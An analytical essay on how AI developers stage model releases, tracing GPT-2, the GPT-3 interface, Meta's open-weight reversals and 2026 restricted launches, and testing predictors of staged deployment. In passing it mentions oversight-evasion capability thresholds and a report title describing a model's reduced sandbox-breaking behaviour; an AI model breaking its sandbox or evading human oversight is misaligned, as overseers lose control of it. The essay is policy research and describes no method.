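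In June, Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and planned to release it. The project had taken him about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him free. OpenAI's head of policy told him more about how people might misuse the model, but this did not fully persuade him. He gave up the plan after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, argued that the model was fairly harmless but that the norm of taking one's time was worth protecting. His copy also turned out to be much worse than the original.

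Google had a commercial reason to offer free computing power, which the Brown students also used. Code for training a large model has to fit particular chips, so people who build on a published model that runs on Google's chips will find it easier to rent more of them. Nvidia, a rival chip maker, published code for training an even larger model on its own hardware but kept that model's weights private. Both companies had an interest in making GPT-2 easy to copy, whatever their researchers thought about the risks.

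OpenAI's restrictions encouraged some of the copying. It let only a few outside research groups work with the larger versions, and named four of them in August. The Grover team wanted to study defences against machine-written propaganda but found the access too limited, so it built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2. A restricted stage is harder to maintain if it excludes people who can build the same thing themselves, particularly if they have a good reason for wanting access.

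Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success. It took roughly four to seven months before a malicious user could download something similar to the largest version. Several companies also followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which publicly supported open-source AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did, and AI21 deferred to OpenAI even though it thought the risk was overstated. Shevlane suggests that companies found it easier than universities to follow the schedule because companies review papers before publication, employ policy and public relations staff, and can tell their researchers what to do.

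The final stage is a weaker example of evidence guiding a release. OpenAI had seen little sign of the disinformation it feared, which was a reason to continue. But by November, similar models had spread so widely that withholding the largest version protected hardly anyone, and Cameron admitted that their spread also contributed to the decision to publish it.

### From downloads to an interface

OpenAI dropped downloads for its next model, GPT-3. It published a paper on the model in May 2020, and in June it announced its first commercial product, an interface that would let customers send text to GPT-3 on remote servers and get text back without receiving a copy of the model. OpenAI could monitor how people used the model, vet companies that wanted to build products on it, and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

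With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI could only publish the model or withhold it. Offering GPT-3 through an interface let the company forbid one dangerous use and permit the rest. Academics could also study GPT-3 without having a copy that might leak, which eased the tradeoff OpenAI had faced with GPT-2 between helping researchers and limiting the model's spread.

GPT-3 was also harder to copy. It had 175 billion parameters and needed over 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. A student with free computing credits could no longer train a comparable model, and Shevlane reports that replication was much slower. Restricting access through an interface might have failed as a safeguard in 2019, because anyone OpenAI turned away could have downloaded a similar model from someone else.

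OpenAI probably chose the interface for both safety and revenue. A member of its policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described putting models behind an interface as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". But Shevlane also says OpenAI intended the interface as a commercial deployment, and other companies were already selling AI this way. OpenAI had been moving away from its nonprofit form and raising capital since 2019. Robin's remark is good evidence that some staff saw the interface as a safety measure, but not that OpenAI would have built one without the prospect of income.

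OpenAI's controls on the interface are better evidence of its motives than the interface itself. A company that cared only about revenue would still keep its weights private, because few people pay for something they can download free. But it would have less reason to turn away paying developers whose products seemed dangerous. OpenAI's vetting therefore suggests that it also cared about preventing harm, or at least about avoiding blame for it.

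GPT-2's release influenced OpenAI's 2020 API, since OpenAI was reacting to the problems it had met. That is path dependence in the broad sense that earlier choices affect later ones. In the narrow sense that earlier choices become harder to reverse, path dependence began only with the API, as OpenAI gained paying customers, monitoring systems and staff who knew how to run them. Some of OpenAI's 2026 restrictions, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's limits on risky cyber requests, extend the 2020 design.

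Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of the weights of their leading models, though neither went through the GPT-2 episode of 2019 as OpenAI did. This is evidence against attributing OpenAI's release practices mainly to that episode. The cost of training and the need to charge for access probably led all three companies to the same arrangement, and probably would have led OpenAI there without GPT-2.

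### Meta's changes of course

Meta is a harder test of path dependence, because it built a large following for open models and then stopped publishing its best ones. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. In July it published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use them commercially. The leak can't have forced this decision, because Meta could have kept the new model on its own servers. But it may have made openness more attractive, since Meta could see how quickly outsiders built on the leaked version.

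By 2025 Meta had almost every reason a company can have to stick to a release policy, and they all favoured more open models. Developers had built tools and products around Llama, staff were used to working openly, and Zuckerberg had publicly argued for openness. Even so, in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from a new team, without downloadable weights. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025, after which Meta formed the team, at great expense, to catch up with its rivals.

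Four months later Meta partly reversed itself again. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* calls this "a return of sorts" after the closed releases. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, "in the coming weeks". Even without that release, Meta had changed its policy three times in three and a half years.

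This record fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument better than a strong theory of lock-in. Meta could switch because it expected to gain and because Zuckerberg could decide without persuading anyone else. Meta seems to have dropped its open policy once the commercial rationale was gone, which suggests that the years of Llama releases were closer to persistence than to path dependence.

Meta's plan to publish Glimmer, a small model, before the larger Spark 1.2 resembles OpenAI's staged release in 2019, but Meta announced both steps on the same day. It had therefore decided, at least provisionally, to publish Spark 1.2's weights before it could see what people did with Glimmer's. OpenAI left its later steps open in February 2019 and said it would discuss its strategy again in six months. Meta also made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, so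 some of Spark 1.2's abilities were already available for download, though presumably not the most dangerous ones.

Two other developments in August could affect how long the new policy lasts. Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. If they adopt demanding criteria and publish them, changing course later would be more embarrassing, though approving criteria gives the directors less control than deciding on each release. The Trump administration also told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), which cites two sources. Open release therefore involves less government scrutiny, which gives Meta another reason to stay with it.

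### Which controls are cheap

Meta's reversals show that a company's past releases are a poor guide to what it wants, but they may still be a good guide to which controls it can impose quickly. OpenAI could restrict Astra within weeks in 2026 because it already had accounts to limit, monitoring to extend and customers who were used to getting its models through a service. It needed new safeguards but not a new way to deliver the model. A developer that only publishes weights, as several leading Chinese companies do with many of their models, would first have to build such a service or find a cloud company to provide it.

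Meta had published weights for years, but unusually for an open developer, it also ran some of the world's largest online services, so it already had the data centres and engineers to host Muse Spark. A small company with the same history of open releases would have found the change much harder. Meta's speed is therefore weak evidence that other open developers could switch as easily.

Moving from hosting a model to publishing its weights is also easier than the reverse. A company can publish the weights quickly, but after that it can impose controls only on its next model. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has a reason to host it first, even if it expects to publish the weights eventually.

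## How the companies compare

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can release it in stages, but in 2026 several developers that hosted their own models opened them to every customer on the first day. The table lists the year's main launches, with one by xAI from 2025 for comparison. "General release" means that any paying customer has access, but free users may not yet.

The dates for Google's Gemini models come from its blog posts and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Most of the other dates come from press reports. For DeepSeek's model and Meta's November models, the date is the day Google Cloud began offering them, which may be later than their first release.

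| Date | Developer and model | First outside users | Wait for general release | Stated reason for restriction | Did wider access depend on evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Paying customers | None | Not restricted | No |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | Two months, until Fable 5 | Cyber misuse | Yes, by Anthropic's account, but with no published standard |
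| 9 June | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | None | Not restricted at launch | It ended the stage that began in April |
| 26 June | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved partners | 13 days | Government request, cyber capability | Partly |
| 10 August | Meta, Muse Glimmer | Anyone, as open weights | None | Not restricted | No |
| 3 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak organisations | Days | Critical cyber rating | Evidence decided the start, a timetable the rest |
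| 30 September | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders and other trusted testers | 13 days | Testing of safeguards, help for defenders | Google said so, but published no criterion beforehand |
| 28 October | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Some cyber defenders | 13 days | The same | The same |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Everyone | None | Not restricted | No |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Verified organisations | None announced | Cyber and biological misuse | No |
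| 9 November | Meta, Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3 | Google Cloud customers, in preview | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 November | Google, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone | None | Not restricted | No |
| 16 November | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Paying customers | None known | None known | Unknown |
| 16 November | DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash update | Google Cloud customers, in preview | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
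| 17 November | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying subscribers | None | Some functions only | No |
| 18 November | Google, Gemini 4 Neon | Paying customers | None | Not restricted | No |

GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon each spent exactly 13 days in restricted access. If the timing of wider access depended on test results, the waits should differ, because some models would need more repairs than others. Equal waits suggest a schedule, although a company could also produce them by planning a two-week trial and getting good results each time.

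The restricted stages of 2026 were all about hacking. Companies had responded differently to biological risk in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons and released them with additional safeguards. The difference makes sense because software companies can use early access to repair their products, while a hospital can't do much in two weeks to prepare for a new pathogen. So the kind of danger may predict the form of a restriction better than the amount of danger does.

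### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's November launch divided access by function rather than by time. When Fable 5.2 blocks a risky request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Organisations that want the unblocked version, Mythos 5.2, apply to one of two verification programmes (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Claude Enterprise customers can skip the cybersecurity programme, but then get Mythos 5.2 only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs.

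Mythos 5.2 is not much more capable than the models Anthropic already sells to everyone. In a test of rediscovering 1,829 known flaws, it found 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic rates the two about equal on its other evaluations. The vetting therefore matters mostly because Mythos lacks safeguards, and less because it is unusually capable.

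Anthropic also loosened restrictions on the public version. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If the classifiers now distinguish attackers from ordinary programmers better, the public can use the model for more tasks at no extra risk. That would be a way to widen access based on evidence without a restricted group, although Anthropic measured the improvement itself.

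### Google's change of course

Google used to release its flagships widely from the start. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the company tested its models extensively but that there was "nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users testing something" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*). Altman makes the same argument for learning from deployment, but here the test group is the whole public. Google's (2026) change log for the Gemini API lists no restricted first stage for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, or for the four main Flash models that followed between May and September.

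Google, by contrast, announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but let only cyber defenders and a few other testers use it (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google would expand access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. According to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told CNBC that starting this way "gives us more confidence" and helps defenders early.

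Google had a safety reason for the change. Its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a significant step up in capability from earlier Gemini models. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three of its thresholds, which concern serious help for cyberattackers, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. Like OpenAI in August, Google restricted a model while still unsure how dangerous it was.

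Leadership explains the change less well, because Sundar Pichai ran Google and Kavukcuoglu was its chief AI architect both before and after. The comparison isn't perfect, since Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had announced new roles for Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Between February and September, Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted models of their own, and the US government intervened in two launches. Google joined the government's voluntary review before Argon's wider release. By September, Google had several reasons to begin with defenders, any of which might have been enough.

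Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by the time the first outside defenders got access. Google may have limited internal use earlier, but by then it restricted only outsiders.

On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, but people on Google's free plan still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Two weeks earlier, Google had said that paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but had set no date, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google therefore chose the next users by payment. The open date is slightly better evidence of staged deployment than OpenAI's promise to widen access to Astra "in the coming days", because a company waiting for results can't know when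 they will be good enough.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, after the first outsiders had access to the model. The 217-page report covers external testing and trusted access, but thezvi complains that he had no way to tell what many of the scores meant. He also quotes Google's statement that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", so Google had some standard for launching, though it published none beforehand.

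### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google repeated the procedure for Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reproduces a post in which Pichai promised to roll the model out "gradually + responsibly", as he had with Argon. Google first gave the model to some of the cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, which vets organisations before giving them restricted models.

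Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* reports that Fairwind has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms. Partners must log each employee's use, run background checks and require phishing-resistant logins. They may not pass on their access or create malware. Google said it would open Carbon to everyone else as soon as possible, after collecting feedback and adjusting its safeguards.

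This is a clear promise of staged deployment, because it makes the next step depend on the first group's experience. But at launch Google linked to the safety report for the Gemini 4 family instead of publishing a separate one for Carbon. Outsiders couldn't compare the safeguards in place on 28 October with those in place on 10 November, when Carbon went on general sale.

Competition could also explain that date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google's cloud service began selling it the same day. Google opened Carbon a day later. It would have had an obvious reason to hurry, since its customers could now buy a rival's new flagship from Google while Google's own was still restricted. However, Argon also opened after 13 days, apparently without a new competitor to prompt it, which counts against this explanation.

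Google then skipped the restricted stage for Hydrogen, a cheaper model with a free tier, and for Neon. TecAdmin (2026) reports that Google promotes Neon as offering nearly Carbon's quality at higher speed, so Google is unlikely to have thought Neon much less dangerous. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the company may have treated an earlier model's release as the trial for the next. Google also sells vetted defenders a separate version of Neon that permits more cyber work, but released it on 23 November, five days after the public version, so defenders had no head start.

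By late November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all adopted similar forms of trusted access. Each sold a guarded model to the public and offered a more permissive version, or more permissive settings, to organisations it had vetted. This may well be a sensible way to handle hacking, but each company used it that month to launch at least one strong model with no restricted first stage.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

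xAI has a weaker record than the other American companies. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and the final version in August, and it released Grok 4 in between. The company had therefore accepted in principle that it should test for dangerous capabilities, but it launched its flagship before it had settled what to do about them. Nor was xAI among the four companies in METR's pilot on the risks of AI agents inside laboratories. xAI hosts Grok on its own systems and could restrict it as easily as OpenAI restricts its models, so the lack of a stage for Grok 4 was a choice and not a technical limit.

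DeepSeek is known mainly for publishing its models' weights, as it did with R1 in January 2025. Other companies can then host the models. Google Cloud, for example, offered an update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in public preview in November 2026. Each host can vet its own customers, but other hosts may not vet theirs.

Alibaba kept the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen4-Max, private, so it could have offered the model to vetted customers first. No report suggests that it did. Alibaba sells access at $1.50 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), compared with $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company has published many smaller Qwen models, so it probably kept its best one private to earn money from it.

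A company may need the Chinese government's approval before it offers AI to the public in China, as Apple's long wait showed. But once approved, the company can release its product to every customer on the same day.

Chinese releases could also count against the danger hypothesis. Anthropic has said that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at cyber exploits. Its developer, Z.ai, has published the weights of many of its models. If a company publishes a model as good at hacking as Mythos with no restricted stage, danger cannot be enough to make a developer stage its release.

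### What the scores measure

Several studies have scored AI companies on safety, but none measured how they release models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is in practices that are known to be possible.

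The frameworks were weakest on the details needed to predict what a company would do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The study concludes that such vague commitments make companies' decisions hard to predict. It also warns that practice may differ from the documents, and that it scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company's score therefore doesn't establish whether it would release a dangerous model to everyone or hold it back for a year.

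The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more than documents. Outside experts grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

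*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero disclosed nothing that earned points, but it may still guard its weights well.

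These studies appeared before the launches of 2026, so their rankings can serve as predictions. The three companies with the best grades in the Index are the same three known to have begun a launch with vetted users in 2026. The grades were less accurate within that group, since OpenAI had a better grade than Google but restricted Astra for less time than Google restricted Argon. OpenAI's first place for disclosure predicted even less, because a company can be open about a short stage.

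None of these studies estimates which facts about a company make staged deployment more likely. A good grade in the Index may predict a cautious launch because both come from the same concern for safety.

### Why the frameworks look alike

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give their frameworks different names, but all three tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike: coercion, imitation and professional norms. Coercion comes from governments and others an organisation depends on, through informal expectations as well as laws. Imitation is common when nobody knows what works, because copying a respected rival is easier to defend than inventing something. Professional norms spread when people with the same training move between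 organisations. Any of these pressures can spread a practice even if it doesn't work well.

All three pressures affected AI frameworks. Governments applied mild coercion at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft that February.

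Companies faced no penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 later introduced fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Neither the commitments nor the law requires staged deployment.

Imitation was easy because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023. SaferAI points out that one company's specific commitment makes it harder for another to call the same step impractical. But imitation can also lower standards, because several companies measure the risk of a release against what competitors have already released. If they all do this, each can relax a little in response to the others.

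The professional pressure comes from a small group of specialists. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and safety researchers have since moved between the two. Outside bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute work with several companies. Researchers who have written a framework at one company bring its assumptions to their next employer.

DiMaggio and Powell's theory may also explain why Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind resemble each other. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public, so that the makers can repair them. A programme that gives defenders a hacking model early follows the same norm. OpenAI and Google could also copy Anthropic's example, and OpenAI had a direct request from the government. If so, vetted access spread quickly partly because it fit an existing norm in cybersecurity, and it might spread more slowly for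 dangers where no such norm exists.

### Joining a scheme without improving

The chemical industry's history is a reason for caution about treating a published framework as evidence of good conduct. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but for years the association had no outside inspectors and no real penalties for members that fell short.

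Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used public records of toxic emissions, weighted by toxicity, from more than 3,000 American facilities between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

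Judging the programme's effect requires comparing members with non-members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members cut emissions from 100 to 80 after joining, while similar companies outside the programme cut theirs from 100 to 70. Members could truthfully advertise a 20% cut, even though the programme had achieved nothing.

King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions. A company with poor practices gains the most from sharing a good reputation with better companies. If nobody can expel or fine it, it can join a self-regulation program and benefit from that reputation without changing its practices. Customers and regulators then find it harder to tell good members from bad ones.

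The Seoul commitments have the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed them, but their later launches were very different. SB 53 and the EU's rules now put penalties behind some written promises, while Responsible Care had no such penalties in those years. But AI has nothing like the public emissions records that King and Lenox used to check members' conduct. A similar test for AI would need a record of every launch, including who got the model first, what the company was waiting for before releasing it more widely, and whether that happened. It would also need developers with comparable models outside the scheme, and very few frontier developers are outside it.

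### The predictors against the record

Each proposed predictor implies an order in which the companies should restrict their launches:

| Predictor | Who should restrict most | Companies that fit | Companies that break the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the model | Developers of the best hacking models | Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google from September | OpenAI and Google in November |
| Commercial incentives | Companies with a lead over rivals | Anthropic with Mythos | Google with Argon |
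| Government pressure | Companies whose launches concern US officials | OpenAI with GPT-5.6, perhaps Google | Anthropic in April |
| Governance structure | Companies with an independent body that can hold a release | Anthropic, compared with Meta and xAI | OpenAI, which waited less than Anthropic or Google |
| Leaders' beliefs | Companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe | Anthropic | xAI |
| Earlier releases | Companies that already host models and vet users | Anthropic and OpenAI | xAI and Alibaba |

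The danger of the model best predicts how the companies rank in their use of staged deployment, and it also explains why Google changed. It does not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon went straight to paying customers in November, unless better safeguards had reduced the remaining danger.

Google is the main problem for the commercial explanation, which implies that a company will restrict a model for longer when it is ahead. Before Google announced Argon, Bloomberg had reported that some people at the company feared the model might not match its rivals, and an independent index reportedly put Argon level with Astra. Carbon then took first place on that index by one point, yet Google restricted both models for 13 days. Carbon's lead was small, though, so a supporter of the commercial explanation might not expect much difference.

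Government pressure explains the staged release of GPT-5.6 almost by definition. It may also explain part of Google's caution, since Google voluntarily tested Argon and Carbon with the US government before releasing them more widely. It can't explain the year's longest restriction, Anthropic's limit on Mythos, which began two months before officials intervened in any launch.

Based on governance structure, OpenAI should be the company most likely to adopt staged deployment because it has a safety committee, so it should have waited longer than Google to release its models. Leaders' beliefs predict Anthropic's behavior well but predict that of Elon Musk's xAI poorly.

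A company's earlier releases are better evidence that it won't stage a launch than that it will. A developer that only publishes weights is very unlikely to do so, but xAI and Alibaba hosted models without first limiting them to vetted users. Google had hosted Gemini for years before it first started a release with vetted users, which it did with Argon. A hosting service is probably the hardest condition in the table to do without, but almost every large developer already has one for commercial reasons.

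## How far prior conditions can explain or predict adoption

Every predictor in the comparison of companies has exceptions, and even one without exceptions could fit by chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each begun a launch with vetted users, while Meta, xAI and Alibaba are not known to have done so. Only the first three companies have the letter "o" in their names, so the letter predicts staged deployment perfectly across the six without explaining it.

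### Few companies and many factors

If a researcher tossed a coin for each of the six companies to decide whether it had some factor, there would be 64 equally likely results. One would match the pattern of adoption exactly. Another would reverse it exactly, and the researcher could report that as a factor that prevents staging. A meaningless factor therefore has a 2/64 chance, or about 3%, of fitting perfectly.

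The more factors researchers examine, such as a company's age, legal form, investors, headquarters and size of safety team, the more likely at least one is to fit by chance. If 20 independent factors each have a 2 in 64 chance of fitting perfectly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (62/64)²⁰, or about 47%. If the researcher allows one exception, 14 of the 64 results count as a fit, and the chance that at least one factor fits rises above 99%.

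A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing the factors and their directions in advance. With six factors, each allowed to fit in only one direction, the probability of a perfect fit by chance falls to 9%. The six predictors in the comparison come closer to being chosen in advance than the letter "o" does, because even before the launches of 2026 there was a reason to expect each of them to matter. But none of the six fits perfectly, so treating them as predictors means allowing exceptions, which makes a chance fit much more likely.

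Studying ten companies instead of six would cut the chance that at least one of 20 factors fits perfectly by luck from 47% to about 4%. Counting launches instead of companies would help less. Anthropic had the same founders and the same trust at its April, June and November launches, so those launches count as only one test of governance structure. They count as several tests of the model's danger, because that changed from launch to launch.

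Combinations of factors make adoption even harder to predict. For instance, a cautious leader might matter only at a company that has a lead over its rivals. Five yes-or-no factors make 32 combinations, and six companies can show at most six of them. Nobody has seen whether a company with any of the other 26 would stage its releases. About 67 million different rules would fit all six companies but give different predictions for the unseen combinations. Most of these rules are implausible, and a researcher could discard many by assuming that a cautious leader never makes a company less cautious. But that assumption comes from general knowledge of companies, not from the six cases.

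### Factors that arrive together

The coin-toss calculation wrongly treats the factors as independent. Cautious founders choose cautious structures and attract cautious staff, as Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits suggests.

When factors overlap, a perfect fit is less likely to arise by chance but harder to interpret. Suppose the 20 factors come in four bundles of five, and each company has either all of a bundle or none of it. Each company's factors then depend on four coin tosses instead of 20, and the chance of a lucky perfect fit falls from 47% to about 12%. But if one factor fits, the other four in its bundle fit equally well. A researcher can then say that something in the bundle is associated with staged deployment, but not whether a law requiring one of the five would affect adoption.

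Whether the founders or the trust led Anthropic to restrict a model may not matter much for predicting whether it will restrict its next dangerous one, as long as the company still has both. But a regulator who wants other companies to set up similar trusts needs to know which was responsible.

The most informative companies are those with only some of the traits that usually occur together. xAI has a fearful leader but launches without restrictions, and OpenAI has a strong safety committee but staged GPT-6 Astra only briefly. Each example is a single company, though, and xAI differs from Anthropic in many other ways.

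### Hindsight

Someone who already knows what a company did can usually find conditions that made it look likely. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, for example, could be used to explain opposite decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus warns both that directors' duties to the public may conflict with financial performance and that safety measures may slow the company compared with competitors.

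When thezvi read the prospectus that month, he thought Anthropic was understating how much it would sacrifice for safety, and that it would not pace the frontier alone. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models regardless of what rivals did. A writer explaining the pause in December could quote the directors' duties and call it predictable, but could also have quoted the warning about competitors if Anthropic had released everything on schedule.

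One way to test such an explanation is to give the prospectus to readers who don't know what happened next and ask them to guess. If they do no better than chance, the conditions in the document explain the decision only in hindsight. The test gets harder as a decision becomes famous, but it would still work for less publicised launches, such as Alibaba's.

Hindsight can mislead sceptics too. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came out close to a product launch or a financing event. Co-founder Jack Clark published one three days after the company confidentially filed for a share offering. Amodei published another warning ten days before Claude Opus 5.5 came out, and his November essay eleven days after the company listed. The newsletter concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

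The more often such events happen, the less surprising the pattern is. If a company has 15 launches or financing events a year, scattered at random, a randomly chosen day has about a 62% chance of falling within eleven days of one, and three random days would all do so about a quarter of the time. The coincidence is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic timed its warnings, and it is weaker still because the newsletter chose these examples after seeing the dates.

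A related mistake is to study only the launches that companies restricted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had frontier safety frameworks when they restricted models in 2026, so a study of those restrictions would find a framework in every case. But Meta also published a framework, in February 2025, and later released Muse Glimmer's weights for anyone to download. Researchers can tell whether a condition makes a difference only if they also study unrestricted launches, which get much less press coverage.

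### Companies that change course

A condition that stays the same cannot by itself explain why a company changes its policy. Google kept its chief executive and chief AI architect when it began restricting its flagship models, and Zuckerberg controlled Meta each time it changed its policy on open weights.

Fixed conditions can still matter by affecting how a company responds to something that changes. For example, two companies might measure danger on the same scale from 0 to 100, with one always restricting models above 60 and the other always restricting models above 80. Both would release a model at 50 to everyone and restrict a model at 90, so they would differ only when a model scored between 60 and 80. An observer who saw only weak models would wrongly conclude that the companies' leaders made no difference.

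On this account, Anthropic's founders may have been just as cautious when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 to everyone as when it held back Mythos two months later. The account also predicts that a company will restrict every later model that is at least as dangerous and no better protected. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra to all paying subscribers in November counts against this account, unless the remaining risk had fallen.

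Comparing one company before and after a change removes some of the overlap between factors, because most of them stay the same. Several other things can still change at once, as they did for Google between February and September. A researcher can partly correct for this by looking at a company that experienced some of the changes but not others. For example, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If developers it covers change their launches that month and comparable developers it doesn't cover do not, the law becomes a better explanation than a general shift in the industry. However, the law will cover most frontier developers, and the few exceptions will mostly be Chinese companies that differ in other respects.

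### Delays that outsiders cannot check

All of these comparisons depend on correct records of the outcomes. If each of the six companies had an independent 10% chance of being misclassified, all six would be classified correctly only 53% of the time. A perfect predictor would then appear to have at least one exception in nearly half of such studies.

Errors are likely because developers report their own delays, as Anthropic did in November when it announced a six-week training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic wrote the plan, announced the delay and will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough to continue. The newsletter makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research on stronger ones. Safety work is exempt, the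 company decides what counts as safety work, and it has not said that anyone will check or publish a log of which jobs used the model.

Press coverage adds little independent confirmation of the delay, because Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, and other journalists all reported it from Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic stood to benefit from looking careful whether or not it was, because, as Karpf noted in September, it was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive was proposing how to slow that race down.

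Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

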